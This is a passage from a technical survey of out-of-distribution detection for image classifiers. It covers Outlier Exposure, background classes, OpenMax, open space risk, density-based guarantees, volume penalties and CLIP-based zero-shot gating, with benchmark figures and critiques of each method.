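Outlier Exposure learns something slightly different. For $\lambda = 1$, an input $x$ comes with its real label a fraction $r(x)$ of the time and with the equal-probability target the rest of the time. The penalty is smallest when the network predicts the average of these targets:

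$$\hat p_k(x) = r(x)\, p_k(x) + \frac{1 - r(x)}{K}$$

The resulting confidence is $r(x)\big[\max_k p_k(x) - \tfrac{1}{K}\big] + \tfrac{1}{K}$. Here are the three scores for a cat and dog classifier, with invented probabilities:

| Input | $r(x)$ | Top class, if relevant | $r(x) \max_k p_k(x)$ | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Blurred cat or dog | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
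| Airplane | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Outlier Exposure gives the airplane a higher confidence score than the blurred pet, although the ideal network assigns the pet a very high probability of being relevant and the airplane a very low one. Uncertainty about the class and uncertainty about relevance both push the confidence towards 1/K, and with two classes it can only range from 0.5 to 1. With ten classes, the pet would score 0.50 and the airplane 0.19.

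Energy-based training, a method from 2020, fits the same scheme. It pushes the energy score up to a level $a$ for relevant inputs and down to a level $b$ for outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that the ideal score is $r(x)\,a + (1 - r(x))\,b$, which ranks inputs exactly as $r(x)$ does.

These results describe ideal networks, which real ones may approach extremely slowly. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore trained real networks on CIFAR-10, mostly with the same architecture and schedule, using OpenImages photographs as outliers. The table shows FPR@95, the percentage of irrelevant images accepted, on kinds of data absent from training. "Background class, $r$" uses only the extra output, and "background class, product" uses the largest class output.

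| Test data | Ordinary classifier | Background class, $r$ | Background class, product | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 47.9 | 2.4 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Uniform noise | 17.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Smooth noise | 65.8 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Celebrity faces | 76.0 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 53.4 | 56.4 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
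| CIFAR-100 | 60.4 | 72.0 | 55.2 | 54.1 |
| Average | 53.0 | 18.8 | 16.5 | 15.2 |

Over five combinations of training and outlier data, the ordinary classifier averaged 60.8%. Every version of Outlier Exposure and the background class improved the average to between 19.2% and 19.7%, but no method was consistently best across datasets.

The averages combine very different results for far and near OOD data. Training on outliers almost eliminated errors on house numbers, classrooms, faces and noise, but barely helped with CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10. The background output alone increased errors on CIFAR-100. When Bitterwolf and colleagues reversed the two datasets' roles and trained on CIFAR-100, every method that used outliers accepted more CIFAR-10 images than the ordinary classifier did. The background output accepted 93.9% of them, compared with 80.6% for the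 ordinary classifier.

A likely reason is that the network learned to recognise which collection a photograph came from. With the background output, the CIFAR-10 network accepted only 0.05% of new OpenImages photographs but 72% of CIFAR-100 ones. Both CIFAR datasets come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so their images share a size, style and processing history that could distinguish them from OpenImages photographs regardless of what they show. The figures for Tiny Images are harder to interpret, since some of those images may well contain cats or trucks, which are CIFAR-10 classes.

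The product helps in these cases because it combines the classifier's uncertainty with the discriminator's. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend it as the safest choice when nobody knows what the irrelevant inputs will be.

They also tried making the gate a separate network, which did worse. On CIFAR-10, a separate discriminator had an average FPR@95 of 23.5%, compared with 19.6% for one that shared every layer but the last with the classifier. Sharing also lowered the FPR@95 of the classifier's confidence, used as a score, from 53.0% to 29.3%, although the classifier's own penalty didn't involve outliers. On CIFAR-100, the classifier's confidence hardly improved on average, and the share of uniform noise it accepted rose from 22.6% to 97.7%.

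### Is "none of these" a class?

In *Open-Category Classification* (2018), Alex Turner argues that a classifier cannot simply learn "unknown" as another class, because the members of that class don't cluster together the way cats do, and because "unknown" describes the state of someone's knowledge rather than a kind of thing. Turner proposes penalising the classifier for the volume of input space it assigns to the known classes.

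One reader of an earlier draft replied that many training sets already have a "none of the above" label. A network that separates what can be labeled from what can't may also be simpler than one that memorises every outlier, in which case a penalty on complexity would favour it. Developers could check this by leaving some kinds of outlier out of training and testing the network on them. Turner answered that outliers would limit "dog" only in the directions where someone had supplied examples. In other directions, "cat", "dog" and "unknown" would all extend indefinitely, with nothing to make "unknown" the default. The reader thought a broad enough set of outliers might solve this, but had no answer for inputs chosen to fool the classifier.

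The objection that "unknown" describes the classifier rather than the input applies much less to "none of these". Whether airplanes are unknown to a classifier depends on its training data, but once the developers have defined "cat" and "dog", an airplane is neither, whatever the training data contained.

Compactness is a more serious problem. The network needs only a boundary around the pets, not a description of everything else, but the outliers must mark that boundary on every side from which irrelevant inputs might come. Hein's theorem supports Turner on this point. Along almost every ray, a ReLU network with a background class eventually gives one of its K + 1 answers a probability close to 1, and that answer might be "none of these" or "dog". A network trained with Outlier Exposure has no background output, so along such a ray it must eventually give a real class a probability close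 to 1.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the background class, and then tested it on the other classes in CIFAR-100. It rejected bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The researchers conclude that a background class works only if the outliers in training closely resemble those that turn up later. They think this condition is often unrealistic, for instance in autonomous driving, where the unexpected inputs are different each time.

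The experiment shows how a background class fails, but it used only two kinds of outlier, cups and skyscrapers, which are unlikely to teach a network much about rodents. Training outliers don't always have to resemble the later ones, since Bitterwolf and colleagues got near-perfect rejection of faces and noise by training with OpenImages. Li and colleagues also measured resemblance by comparing text representations of the classes from BERT, a language model. These are a rough guide to how things look, and "mouse" may be close to "keyboard" because a mouse is also a computer device.

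Both sets of results on near OOD data indicate that an irrelevant input is likely to get through if it resembles a known class more than it resembles any outlier. For example, the pressure ulcer gate at Eulji University Hospital let through most wounds of other kinds.

### What rejection costs on relevant inputs

A classifier trained to be unsure about many kinds of unfamiliar images may also become unsure about unfamiliar images of classes it knows, such as cats. Li and colleagues tested this with two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with Outlier Exposure, using reduced photographs from Tiny ImageNet-597 as the outliers. Outlier Exposure improved detection of new classes in most of their tests, though not on MNIST digits, perhaps because digits look unlike photographs. But it reduced the network's accuracy by more than 10% on images with covariate shift.

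This matters because accuracy measures whether the network picks the right label, whether or not a gate rejects the input. A person can still review a rejected cartoon cat. But if the network can no longer recognise it, lowering the threshold won't restore that ability.

Li and colleagues also report a significant loss of accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, which other experiments don't clearly support. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training, 95.1% with Outlier Exposure and 95.2% with a background class. They used different outliers and a different network, though, and didn't test covariate shift.

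It isn't obvious why accuracy falls so far. The penalty only pushes the network toward equal probabilities on outliers, and the network could become less confident about a cartoon cat while still ranking "cat" first. Perhaps flattening the probabilities leaves such small differences between the classes that minor features of the image determine which one ranks first. A background class might reduce accuracy less, because the network can move probability to the extra output without changing the order of the other classes. This is a guess, since Li and colleagues didn't measure the effect of a background class on covariate shift.

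### Softer labels for outliers

Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, argue that equal probabilities are the wrong target. A school bus is an outlier for a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks, but it looks much more like a truck than a cat. Teaching the network that all three are equally likely erases that relationship, which they call over-softening. Their method, Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure, takes the network's own prediction for the outlier and flattens it with a temperature $T$:

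$$q_T = \text{softmax}(z / T)$$

Suppose the school bus gets logits of 4 for truck, 1 for dog and 0 for cat. Its ordinary probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. With $T = 4$, the target becomes 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20, which is much flatter but still gives truck the highest probability. The network learns to match this target while adjusting $T$ between 1 and 10 to bring the target closer to equal probabilities. Ordinary Outlier Exposure corresponds to an infinite temperature.

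Their theory is suggestive at best. They derive an upper limit on the gap between the average scores of relevant inputs and outliers, and show that flattening the outliers' predictions too much lowers that limit. But raising the limit doesn't guarantee that a network's actual gap will get any closer to it.

The experiments compare AOE with several other methods under the same protocol. The table gives FPR@95 for near and far OOD data. LogitNorm trains the network on logits rescaled to a fixed length and uses no outliers. OCL is a version of the background class.

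| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, MSP | 48.2 | 31.7 | 54.8 | 58.7 | 54.8 | 35.4 |
| LogitNorm | 29.3 | 13.8 | 62.9 | 53.6 | 57.8 | 25.3 |
| Background class (OCL) | 22.6 | 14.4 | 30.5 | 51.1 | 51.6 | 34.3 |
| Outlier Exposure | 19.8 | 13.1 | 30.7 | 54.8 | 52.6 | 35.2 |
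| AOE, joint training | 17.4 | 10.6 | 30.1 | 46.1 | 50.8 | 33.1 |

AOE beat Outlier Exposure in every column, usually by two or three percentage points. Some of the gains in the abstract are slightly larger because they use the better of two versions of AOE for each column.

Some of the simpler alternatives came close to AOE. On CIFAR-10, a fixed temperature of 4.5 gave 18.7% for near data and 11.4% for far data, and the far results of both methods varied by more than a percentage point between runs. Wan and colleagues also tried random soft labels, which presumably carry no information about what an outlier looks like. These gave 30.4% on the near test for CIFAR-100, against 30.1% for AOE. The relationship between school buses and trucks may therefore matter less than the argument implies, although AOE had a larger lead on far data.

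On ImageNet-200, which has 200 classes and larger photographs, no method gained much from outliers. The outliers were photographs from the other 800 ImageNet classes, so they matched the task about as closely as could be hoped, but Outlier Exposure improved the near result by only 2.3 percentage points and left the far result almost unchanged. By AUROC, the ordinary classifier did better on far data (0.901) than either outlier method (0.882 for Outlier Exposure and 0.892 for AOE). LogitNorm, which doesn't train on outliers, did better still, at 0.933.

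The choice of tests could explain why the large gains on near data for the two CIFAR datasets seem to contradict the results with OpenImages. Each near figure averages the results on the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet. The training outliers came from Tiny ImageNet-597, a separate set of reduced-size ImageNet photographs that shares no categories with the test sets. A network trained on CIFAR-100 that rejected every Tiny ImageNet picture and accepted 61% of CIFAR-10 pictures would average about 30.7%, the figure for Outlier Exposure. It would have learned to recognise reduced-size ImageNet photographs but would still be poor at rejecting CIFAR-10 pictures.

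### An extra output without an outlier set

Collecting outliers takes work, and the choice of outliers biases the gate. Taha, Montavon and Körber (2025), in *Drainage*, add an extra output that needs no examples of its own. They designed it mainly for training sets with wrong labels, where an image of a whale might carry the label "great white shark". Let $p_t$ be the probability of the labeled class, $p_d$ that of the extra "drainage" output, and $p_J$ the total for all the other classes. The penalty is

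$$\log\left(1 + \alpha\,\frac{p_d + p_J}{p_t} + \beta\,\frac{p_J}{p_d}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. It is lowest when all the probability is on the labeled class. If the network can't justify that label, moving probability from the other classes to the drainage output still reduces the penalty. For example, with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and $p_t = 0.2$, a network that gives 0.1 to drainage and 0.7 to the other classes pays 2.48. Swapping those two numbers cuts the penalty to 1.64.

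In one test, Taha and colleagues gave the MNIST training images of 7s, 8s and 9s random labels from 0 to 6. The network then assigned test images of those three digits to drainage, its "none of the above" answer. However, the network had seen many 7s, 8s and 9s in training, and their contradictory labels marked them as odd. Random labels average out to equal probabilities for each class, so training an ordinary classifier on the same data would in effect be Outlier Exposure with those digits as the outliers.

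For classes entirely absent from training, Taha and colleagues changed the design and fixed the drainage logit at a constant $c$. The probability of drainage is then

$$p_d = \frac{e^c}{e^c + \sum_k e^{z_k}},$$

which depends on the input only through $\sum_k e^{z_k}$. It therefore ranks inputs exactly as the energy score does. What changes is the training. Adding a number to every class logit no longer cancels, because the drainage logit stays where it is, so the overall level of the logits now affects the penalty. This gives the network a reason to raise its logits on relevant inputs, although nothing directly teaches it to lower them on an airplane.

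They removed four classes at a time from CIFAR-10 and tested whether the network could detect them. The average AUROC over five choices of classes rose from 0.673 with ordinary training and MSP to 0.724 with drainage. On house numbers, it rose from 0.910 to 0.923. Nearly all the gain came from the new penalty, since MSP on the drainage network scored 0.722 and 0.920. But the network had only three convolutional layers, and Vaze and colleagues reached 0.936 on CIFAR-10 in the same kind of test with a stronger network and no extra output. It is unclear whether drainage would improve that network.

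The drainage output also responds to images that are relevant but unusual. When Taha and colleagues sorted images from the web by their drainage probability, mislabeled animals, including a whale, ranked near the top, but so did drawings, including one of an axolotl. A developer cleaning up a training set might want to look at both kinds. A gate that rejected them would be wrong to reject the axolotl, and would be right to reject the whale only if its classes didn't include "whale".

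### Can noise or synthetic images replace collected outliers?

Noise costs nothing and never runs out. But if the outlier set is uniform noise, its density is the same everywhere, and with $\lambda = 1$ the ideal discriminator outputs

$$r(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + 1}$$

for inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This ranks inputs exactly as a perfect density model would. Bitterwolf and colleagues take this as further evidence against density gates, since learning to tell photographs from static gives a network little reason to learn about other photographs. Some training methods search for the noise that the network is most confident about, which makes the task harder but still supplies no pictures of airplanes.

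The networks trained with OpenImages outliers rejected almost all noise, although they had seen none in training. A photograph collection therefore seems to be a reasonable substitute for noise as training data, but the reverse works poorly.

Other methods alter collected outliers for more variety. Wan and colleagues included three of these in their comparison. MixOE, which blends relevant images with outliers, did worse than an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, accepting 51.5% of near data and 33.8% of far data. DOE transforms outliers to make them harder to detect, and DAL searches for the worst case within a set distance of the outlier distribution. On CIFAR-100, DOE accepted 45.4% of far data and DAL accepted 47.3%, both better than Outlier Exposure's 54.8%. On CIFAR-10, DOE accepted 15.6% of far data and DAL accepted 21.4%, both worse than Outlier Exposure's 13.1%. DOE also reduced accuracy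 on ImageNet-200 from 86.4% to 79.9%.

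## Confining each class to a bounded region

An outlier set limits a class only on the sides the outliers come from. Another group of methods rejects inputs by default. Each class covers only the neighbourhood of its own training examples, and the gate rejects everything else, including inputs that nobody thought to collect. These methods need a distance measure to define the neighbourhood, and with a bad one, an airplane can lie close to the dogs or a cartoon cat far from the cats.

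### Open space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the idea its standard form. They began with the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that, in its basic version, separates two classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the examples of both. If the classes are "dog" and "frog or bird", the SVM labels everything on the dog side of the boundary a dog, including any raccoon that falls there, however far it lies from the dogs in the training set.

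Let open space $O$ be the region far from all the training examples, and let $S$ be a large ball that contains the examples and the part of open space under consideration. If $f(x) = 1$ when the classifier accepts $x$ as a dog and 0 otherwise, the open space risk is

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_S f(x)\,dx},$$

the share of the accepted region that lies in open space. Scheirer and colleagues propose to minimise the sum of this risk and the training error, with a constant that sets the balance between them.

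Suppose the dog examples fill a disc of radius 1, and $S$ is a disc of radius 10. A straight boundary through the centre of $S$ gives "dog" an area of $50\pi$, of which $\pi$ is near the examples, so the risk is 49/50, or 0.98. Accepting only a disc of radius 1.1 around the examples lowers the risk to 0.17. This ratio is much less useful when there are many dimensions. In 784 dimensions, a ball of radius 1.01 has over 2,400 times the volume of a ball of radius 1, so a region 1% wider than the examples already has a risk of 0.9996.

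Scheirer and colleagues call their formula "only one theoretical possibility", and it doesn't specify where open space begins. They point out that open space can't be defined as everything outside the true class, because finding the true class is the whole task. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) sets out a later definition, in which open space is everything outside the balls of radius $r$ around the training examples. A developer must still choose $r$ and the space in which to draw the balls.

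Scheirer and colleagues' 1-vs-set machine adds a second plane parallel to the first and accepts only what lies between them. This removes a lot of open space, but the slab is still infinite in every direction parallel to the planes. *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) gives a condition for bounding the region. If a score is a non-negative combination of functions that decrease with distance from the training data, a threshold on it can bring the open space risk to zero. This also holds after projecting the data onto fewer dimensions, but the risk is then zero only in the projected space. In the original space, the accepted region may extend forever in the directions that the projection discards.

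### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, applied this to a trained neural network by measuring distances between lists of logits. They expected each class to produce a consistent pattern across all the logits. A photograph of a hammerhead shark, for example, also raises the logits of other sharks and of whales, but not that of "baseball". A picture of something else might get a high hammerhead logit without the rest of the pattern. Their method, OpenMax, replaces the softmax and works as follows:

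1. For each class $c$, average the logit vectors of the training images that the network classifies correctly. The result is the class mean $\mu_c$.
2. Measure the distance from each of these images to $\mu_c$, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances (20 of them in the main experiments). The fitted curve $W_c$ rises from 0 to 1 with distance and estimates the probability that an image is an outlier for the class.
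3. For a new image, rank the classes by their logits. Multiply the logit $z_c$ of the class in place $i$, for the top $\alpha$ classes, by $\omega_c = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha} W_c$. Bendale and Boult used $\alpha = 10$.
4. Add up what this removed, $z_0 = \sum_c z_c (1 - \omega_c)$, and make it the logit of an extra class, "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to all K + 1 logits. Reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the largest probability is below a threshold.

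The formula in step 3 follows the paper's text. The printed algorithm has $1 - W_c$ in place of $W_c$, which would penalise the most typical images.

Suppose a ten-class network gives "dog" a logit of 10 and every other class 0, so the softmax probability of "dog" is 0.9996. If the logits are close to the dog mean and $W$ is 0.05, OpenMax moves 0.45 of the dog logit to "unknown", and "dog" keeps a probability of 0.999. If they are far from the mean and $W$ is 0.9, OpenMax moves 8.1, and "unknown" gets a probability of 0.995.

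Bendale and Boult prove that OpenMax bounds open space risk in logit space, but the argument works only if the logits being scaled down are positive. For example, three classes might have the logits (−6, −9, −10), with $\alpha = 3$ and an input so far from every mean that each $W$ is 1. OpenMax multiplies −6 by 1/3, which raises it to −2, and gives "unknown" a logit of −7. The confidence in the first class rises from 0.936 to 0.975, although the input is an outlier for all three classes. Thresholding $W$ directly would avoid this.

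The test of OpenMax used AlexNet, 50,000 ImageNet validation images and 30,000 irrelevant images. Half of the irrelevant images came from 360 categories that ImageNet had dropped, and the other half were the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues. OpenMax handled 9,847 more images correctly than the plain network, and 3,450 more than softmax with the best confidence threshold. A perfect filter for irrelevant images would have gained 30,000, since the plain network mislabels all of them. OpenMax scored 0.595 on the F-measure, which here combines correct labels, wrong labels and irrelevant images accepted. A 1-vs-set machine on the same logits scored 0.407.

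OpenMax did best on the fooling images, which had been evolved to raise the score of one class without regard to related classes. Bendale and Boult concede that it is unlikely to reject an unknown class that closely resembles a known one, such as another kind of shark. It also tends to reject images with several objects. It rejected a training image of an agama, a kind of lizard, together with a jeep, but accepted separate crops of the two. Both are ImageNet classes, and the distance for the whole image was large because the combination was unusual.

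The class means may not matter much. *MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) drops both the means and the distances to them, fits its model directly to the logits, and reports better results than OpenMax. OpenMax doesn't avoid using outliers either, since the OpenMax paper suggests using some sample images from unknown classes to choose the final threshold, the number of extreme distances and $\alpha$.

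### Learning a boundary from one class

One-class classification means learning a boundary from examples of a single class. It suits tasks such as monitoring a helicopter gearbox, where there are many recordings of normal running but few of failures. A gate can treat all relevant inputs as one class or learn a separate boundary for each label.

A common version is the one-class SVM with a radial basis function. It accepts $x$ when

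$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_i\|^2} > \rho,$$

where training chooses the weights $\alpha_i \geq 0$ and the threshold $\rho > 0$. Far from all the examples $x_i$, the sum shrinks to zero, so the accepted region is bounded. Replacing the exponential with a linear function brings back the half-space, as Scheirer and colleagues note.

On raw images, the distance in this formula is the Euclidean distance between pixels, which is a poor measure of relevance. For example, a handwritten 1 might be a white stroke 2 pixels wide and 20 tall on a black background. Moving it two pixels to the side changes 80 pixels, so the shifted copy is $\sqrt{80}$, or about 8.9, away from the original. An entirely black image differs from the original in only 40 pixels and is about 6.3 away. Any ball centered on the original that includes the shifted copy therefore also includes the black image. With enough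 examples of shifted 1s, a developer could use smaller balls, but no collection of cat photographs covers every pose, position and background.

### RBF networks with a reject option

A network can learn a better space in which to measure distance. Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, kept the lower layers of an ordinary network, which turn an image into features $e(x)$, and replaced the last layer with a distance for each class:

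$$d_k(x) = \|A_k^\top e(x) + b_k\|_p^p$$

Training sets the matrix $A_k$ and the vector $b_k$, and $p$ is 1 or 2. The network chooses the class with the smallest distance and rejects the input if even that distance exceeds a threshold $T$. The training penalty pulls each example towards its own class $y$ and pushes it at least $\lambda$ away from the others:

$$d_y(x) + \sum_{j \neq y} \max(0,\, \lambda - d_j(x))$$

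Training the feature layers and the last layer together avoids some of the trouble that Goodfellow and colleagues had with RBF networks. On MNIST, the best versions were about 99.2% accurate without rejection, compared with 99.06% for an ordinary network with the same feature layers. These accuracy tests included no irrelevant inputs.

Habib Zadeh and colleagues wanted to make each class's region in feature space "finite and narrow", but their most accurate versions don't guarantee this. The network has ten features, which $A_k$ reduces to two numbers, and the distance $d_k$ depends only on those two. Changing the features in any of the eight remaining directions leaves $d_k$ the same, so the region can extend without limit. The versions that weight all ten features equally do give bounded regions. With the best choice of $p$, they were 98.4–98.6% accurate, whether they used LeNet5's older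 penalty or either of the two penalties that beat the ordinary network.

Even a bounded region in feature space can contain irrelevant images. Habib Zadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the feature layers may map an input into an accepted region when the gate should reject it, though they call this uncommon. The penalty does not discourage this, because every training example belongs to a class. The jungle, desert and snow network has the same problem. The proposed remedy is to train on irrelevant examples and push them at least $\lambda$ from every class, which again requires an outlier set.

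### A guarantee far from the data

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, measure distance in pixel space instead, so the feature layers can't undermine it. They fit one density $p(x)$ to relevant images and another, $q(x)$, to an outlier set, and use the two to adjust an ordinary classifier's probabilities $p_k(x)$:

$$\hat p_k(x) = r(x)\, p_k(x) + \frac{1 - r(x)}{K}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + \lambda\, q(x)}$$

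The constant $\lambda$ is the assumed ratio of irrelevant to relevant inputs, which Meinke and Hein set to 1. The output of an ideal network trained with Outlier Exposure would follow the same formula, but here $r(x)$ comes from densities whose behaviour far from the data is known.

Both densities are mixtures of 100 Gaussians, and training keeps every Gaussian in $q$ at least twice as wide as the widest in $p$. The narrower Gaussians fade faster, so $p(x)/q(x)$ tends to zero far from the data. Even if the ordinary classifier is certain of its answer, the adjusted probability satisfies

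$$\hat p_k(x) \leq \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{K-1}{\lambda} \cdot \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right),$$

which therefore tends to 1/K. In one dimension, let $p$ be a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $q$ one with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The ratio is $2e^{-3x^2/8}$, and with ten classes no probability can exceed 11% once $x$ is more than 3.73 from zero. The theorem gives an explicit distance of this kind for the full model and any chosen limit above 1/K. It holds for ReLU classifiers, whose unadjusted confidence would approach 1.

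Meinke and Hein also limit the confidence throughout a ball around an image, by bounding $p$ from above and $q$ from below within the ball. For each dataset, they computed such balls around 200 images of uniform noise, with the limit at 1.1 times 1/K. The balls were large, but none contained a training or test image.

The distance behind these guarantees is the Mahalanobis distance again, this time on pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, while those in static are unrelated, so static lies far away by this measure. That is a good reason to expect it to detect noise. It gives much less reason to expect a photograph of an airplane to lie far from photographs of pets, since both are smooth in the same way. The AUROC results fit this:

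| Relevant data | Irrelevant data | Ordinary classifier | Outlier Exposure | Meinke and Hein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 0.892 | 0.958 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.953 | 0.942 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.786 | 0.816 | 0.802 |
| CIFAR-100 | Smoothed noise | 0.734 | 0.869 | 0.946 |

Both methods used the same training outliers, from 80 Million Tiny Images. The densities helped with noise, but the method did slightly worse than Outlier Exposure alone on the near OOD data in the first three rows. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) concede that the earlier method guarantees nothing for inputs close to the relevant data, because Gaussian mixtures are too weak a model of complex images.

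The guarantee also has drawbacks for relevant inputs. Meinke and Hein claim no loss of accuracy, and the error rose by at most 0.2 percentage points on four of five datasets, but on CIFAR-100 it rose from 23.3% to 25.9%. The classifier also gave 5.3% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images a confidence below 11%, the limit for the certified noise, so a gate that used this limit as its threshold would reject them.

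### Conservative concepts

AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, has a version of the bounded class. In a talk that *Open-Category Classification* quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines showing a system five burritos. He wants it to learn a rule that accepts those five and as little else as possible, rather than the simplest rule that separates burritos from other things. The rule should leave just enough room for a new burrito that is not "molecularly identical" to one of the five.

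Such caution is useful because the system may have to make a burrito as well as recognise one. It might then search for whatever its classifier rates most highly, and if "burrito" extends far beyond the examples, the search may end at something inedible. A conservative concept keeps the search close to things people have already approved. But the five examples don't determine how far beyond them the concept should extend. If all five contain beans, they don't show whether one with beef still counts as a burrito, so that limit must be based on other information.

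"Knows What It Knows" (KWIK), a framework from 2008, requires the learner to either answer correctly or output "I don't know", in which case a person supplies the answer. It may output "I don't know" only a limited number of times. If the learner has a finite family of candidate rules and the supplied answers contain no errors, it can keep every rule that fits the answers so far, give an answer when the remaining rules all agree, and output "I don't know" when they don't. Each supplied answer then eliminates at least one rule, so a family of 1,000 rules needs at most 999 supplied answers.

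KWIK lets an adversary choose the inputs, so Alex Turner appears to be mistaken when he objects that it assumes independent inputs from a single distribution. KWIK's demanding assumption is that the correct rule belongs to the family of rules the learner considers. If every rule in the family answers "cat" or "dog", the learner cannot represent the fact that an airplane is neither. Turner's other objection is stronger. No efficient KWIK method was known for families as complex as neural networks. Among all the networks that fit the answers so far, some will disagree about almost any new photograph, so a learner that answered only when they all agreed would almost always ask for the label instead. KWIK does not use a measure of distance, and its results depend on how well someone has chosen the family.

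Turner also cites Jessica Taylor's "conservative classifiers" (2016), which reject examples from distributions too far from the training distribution. Distance between distributions is not the same as relevance, as a source of cartoon cats shows.

### Penalising volume

Turner's own proposal changes the training penalty. Let $V(f)$ be the share of the input space that a classifier $f$ assigns to known classes, with everything else labeled "unknown". Training would minimise

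$$\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda R(f) + g(V(f)),$$

where $\ell$ is the usual penalty for a wrong answer, $R$ penalises complicated classifiers, and $g$ turns the volume into a number of useful size. The volume term shrinks the classes towards their examples, and the complexity term stops them from becoming a scatter of tiny regions around individual images. If a few relevant examples lie far from the rest, the classifier may give them up to save volume. More examples of the same kind would raise the cost of doing so until the class expanded to include them.

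Turner recognises that the raw share $V$ would be negligible in the total. Halving the radius of a ball in 784 dimensions leaves $2^{-784}$, or about $10^{-236}$, of its volume, so even a slight tightening makes the penalty practically zero, and it has no further effect on training. Taking the logarithm solves this problem because each halving then lowers the penalty by 543. But the logarithm falls without limit as the volume approaches zero, so labeling everything "unknown" would minimise the total. A reader noticed a similar flaw in a version that multiplied the error by the volume, and concluded that the two should be added.

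A more basic problem with using volume in pixel space is that nearly all possible images look like static. A digit classifier that labels static "unknown" has already reduced $V$ almost to zero, even if it still labels every shoe, face and airplane as a digit. Rejecting those images as well would hardly reduce $V$ further.

Turner's preferred remedy is to measure volume in a smaller space. A variational autoencoder learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers, its code, and the classifier works on the codes. Turner would estimate the volume of the known classes by sampling the space of codes from the outside inwards, along a grid of lines, until each line meets a known class. Turner argues that the inside can be ignored because in many dimensions almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface.

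The computation required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as Turner acknowledges. With ten lines to a side, three dimensions need a grid of 100 lines for each direction of search, and 20 dimensions need $10^{19}$. The shortcut works only in a space with many dimensions, where the grid requires too much computation. In 20 dimensions, the inner ball with 90% of the radius still holds 12% of the volume. In 100 dimensions it holds about 0.003%, but the grid then needs $10^{99}$ lines.

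The remedy also assumes that the autoencoder gives irrelevant images codes outside the regions of the known classes. Turner says the space of codes must have enough dimensions to make this possible, but enough dimensions don't guarantee that it will happen. Training only on pets doesn't teach the autoencoder to keep the codes of airplanes separate from those of dogs. An earlier draft, *Ambiguity Detection*, raises this doubt: assuming that the codes represent unseen data well may bring back the assumption that future data resemble the training data. Turner later decided that the objection was not disqualifying, because the codes would still approximate how much of the space each class occupies. But knowing how much space the dogs occupy doesn't show whether an airplane's code lies among theirs.

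The post reports no experiment, but it suggests comparing a volume-penalising classifier with an ordinary one on an input space small enough to list in full, such as the 512 possible black-and-white images of 3 by 3 pixels. Decision trees, which classify by a series of yes/no tests, would also allow the volume assigned to each class to be calculated exactly. For example, a tree that labels a single grey pixel "cat" when its value, from 0 to 255, is above 200 assigns 55 of the 256 possible inputs, or 21%, to a known class. Either test could show whether the penalty shrinks the region assigned to each class as intended, but spaces that small contain no equivalent of a photograph of an airplane among the static.

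## Pretrained models that are told the task in words

A network trained only on cats and dogs is unlikely to learn the features that identify an airplane. Developers can now build on networks trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, which supply many of these missing features. Some of these networks also take class names as text, so a cat and dog classifier needs no labelled photographs. The gate still lacks information about which irrelevant inputs to expect, and this causes much of the remaining error.

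### Comparing an image with class names

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for text. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images, so that each image's embedding points in roughly the same direction as its caption's. To build a classifier, a developer writes a sentence for each class, such as "this is a photo of a cat", and embeds it. The classifier then picks the class whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity $s_k(x)$ to the image's embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because the model is trained on no examples for the task. If the only classes are "cat" and "dog", the classifier still gives an image of an airplane one of those labels.

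Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, added a gate that needs only the class names. Their score, Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), applies a softmax with temperature $\tau$ to the similarities:

$$s_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{s_k(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

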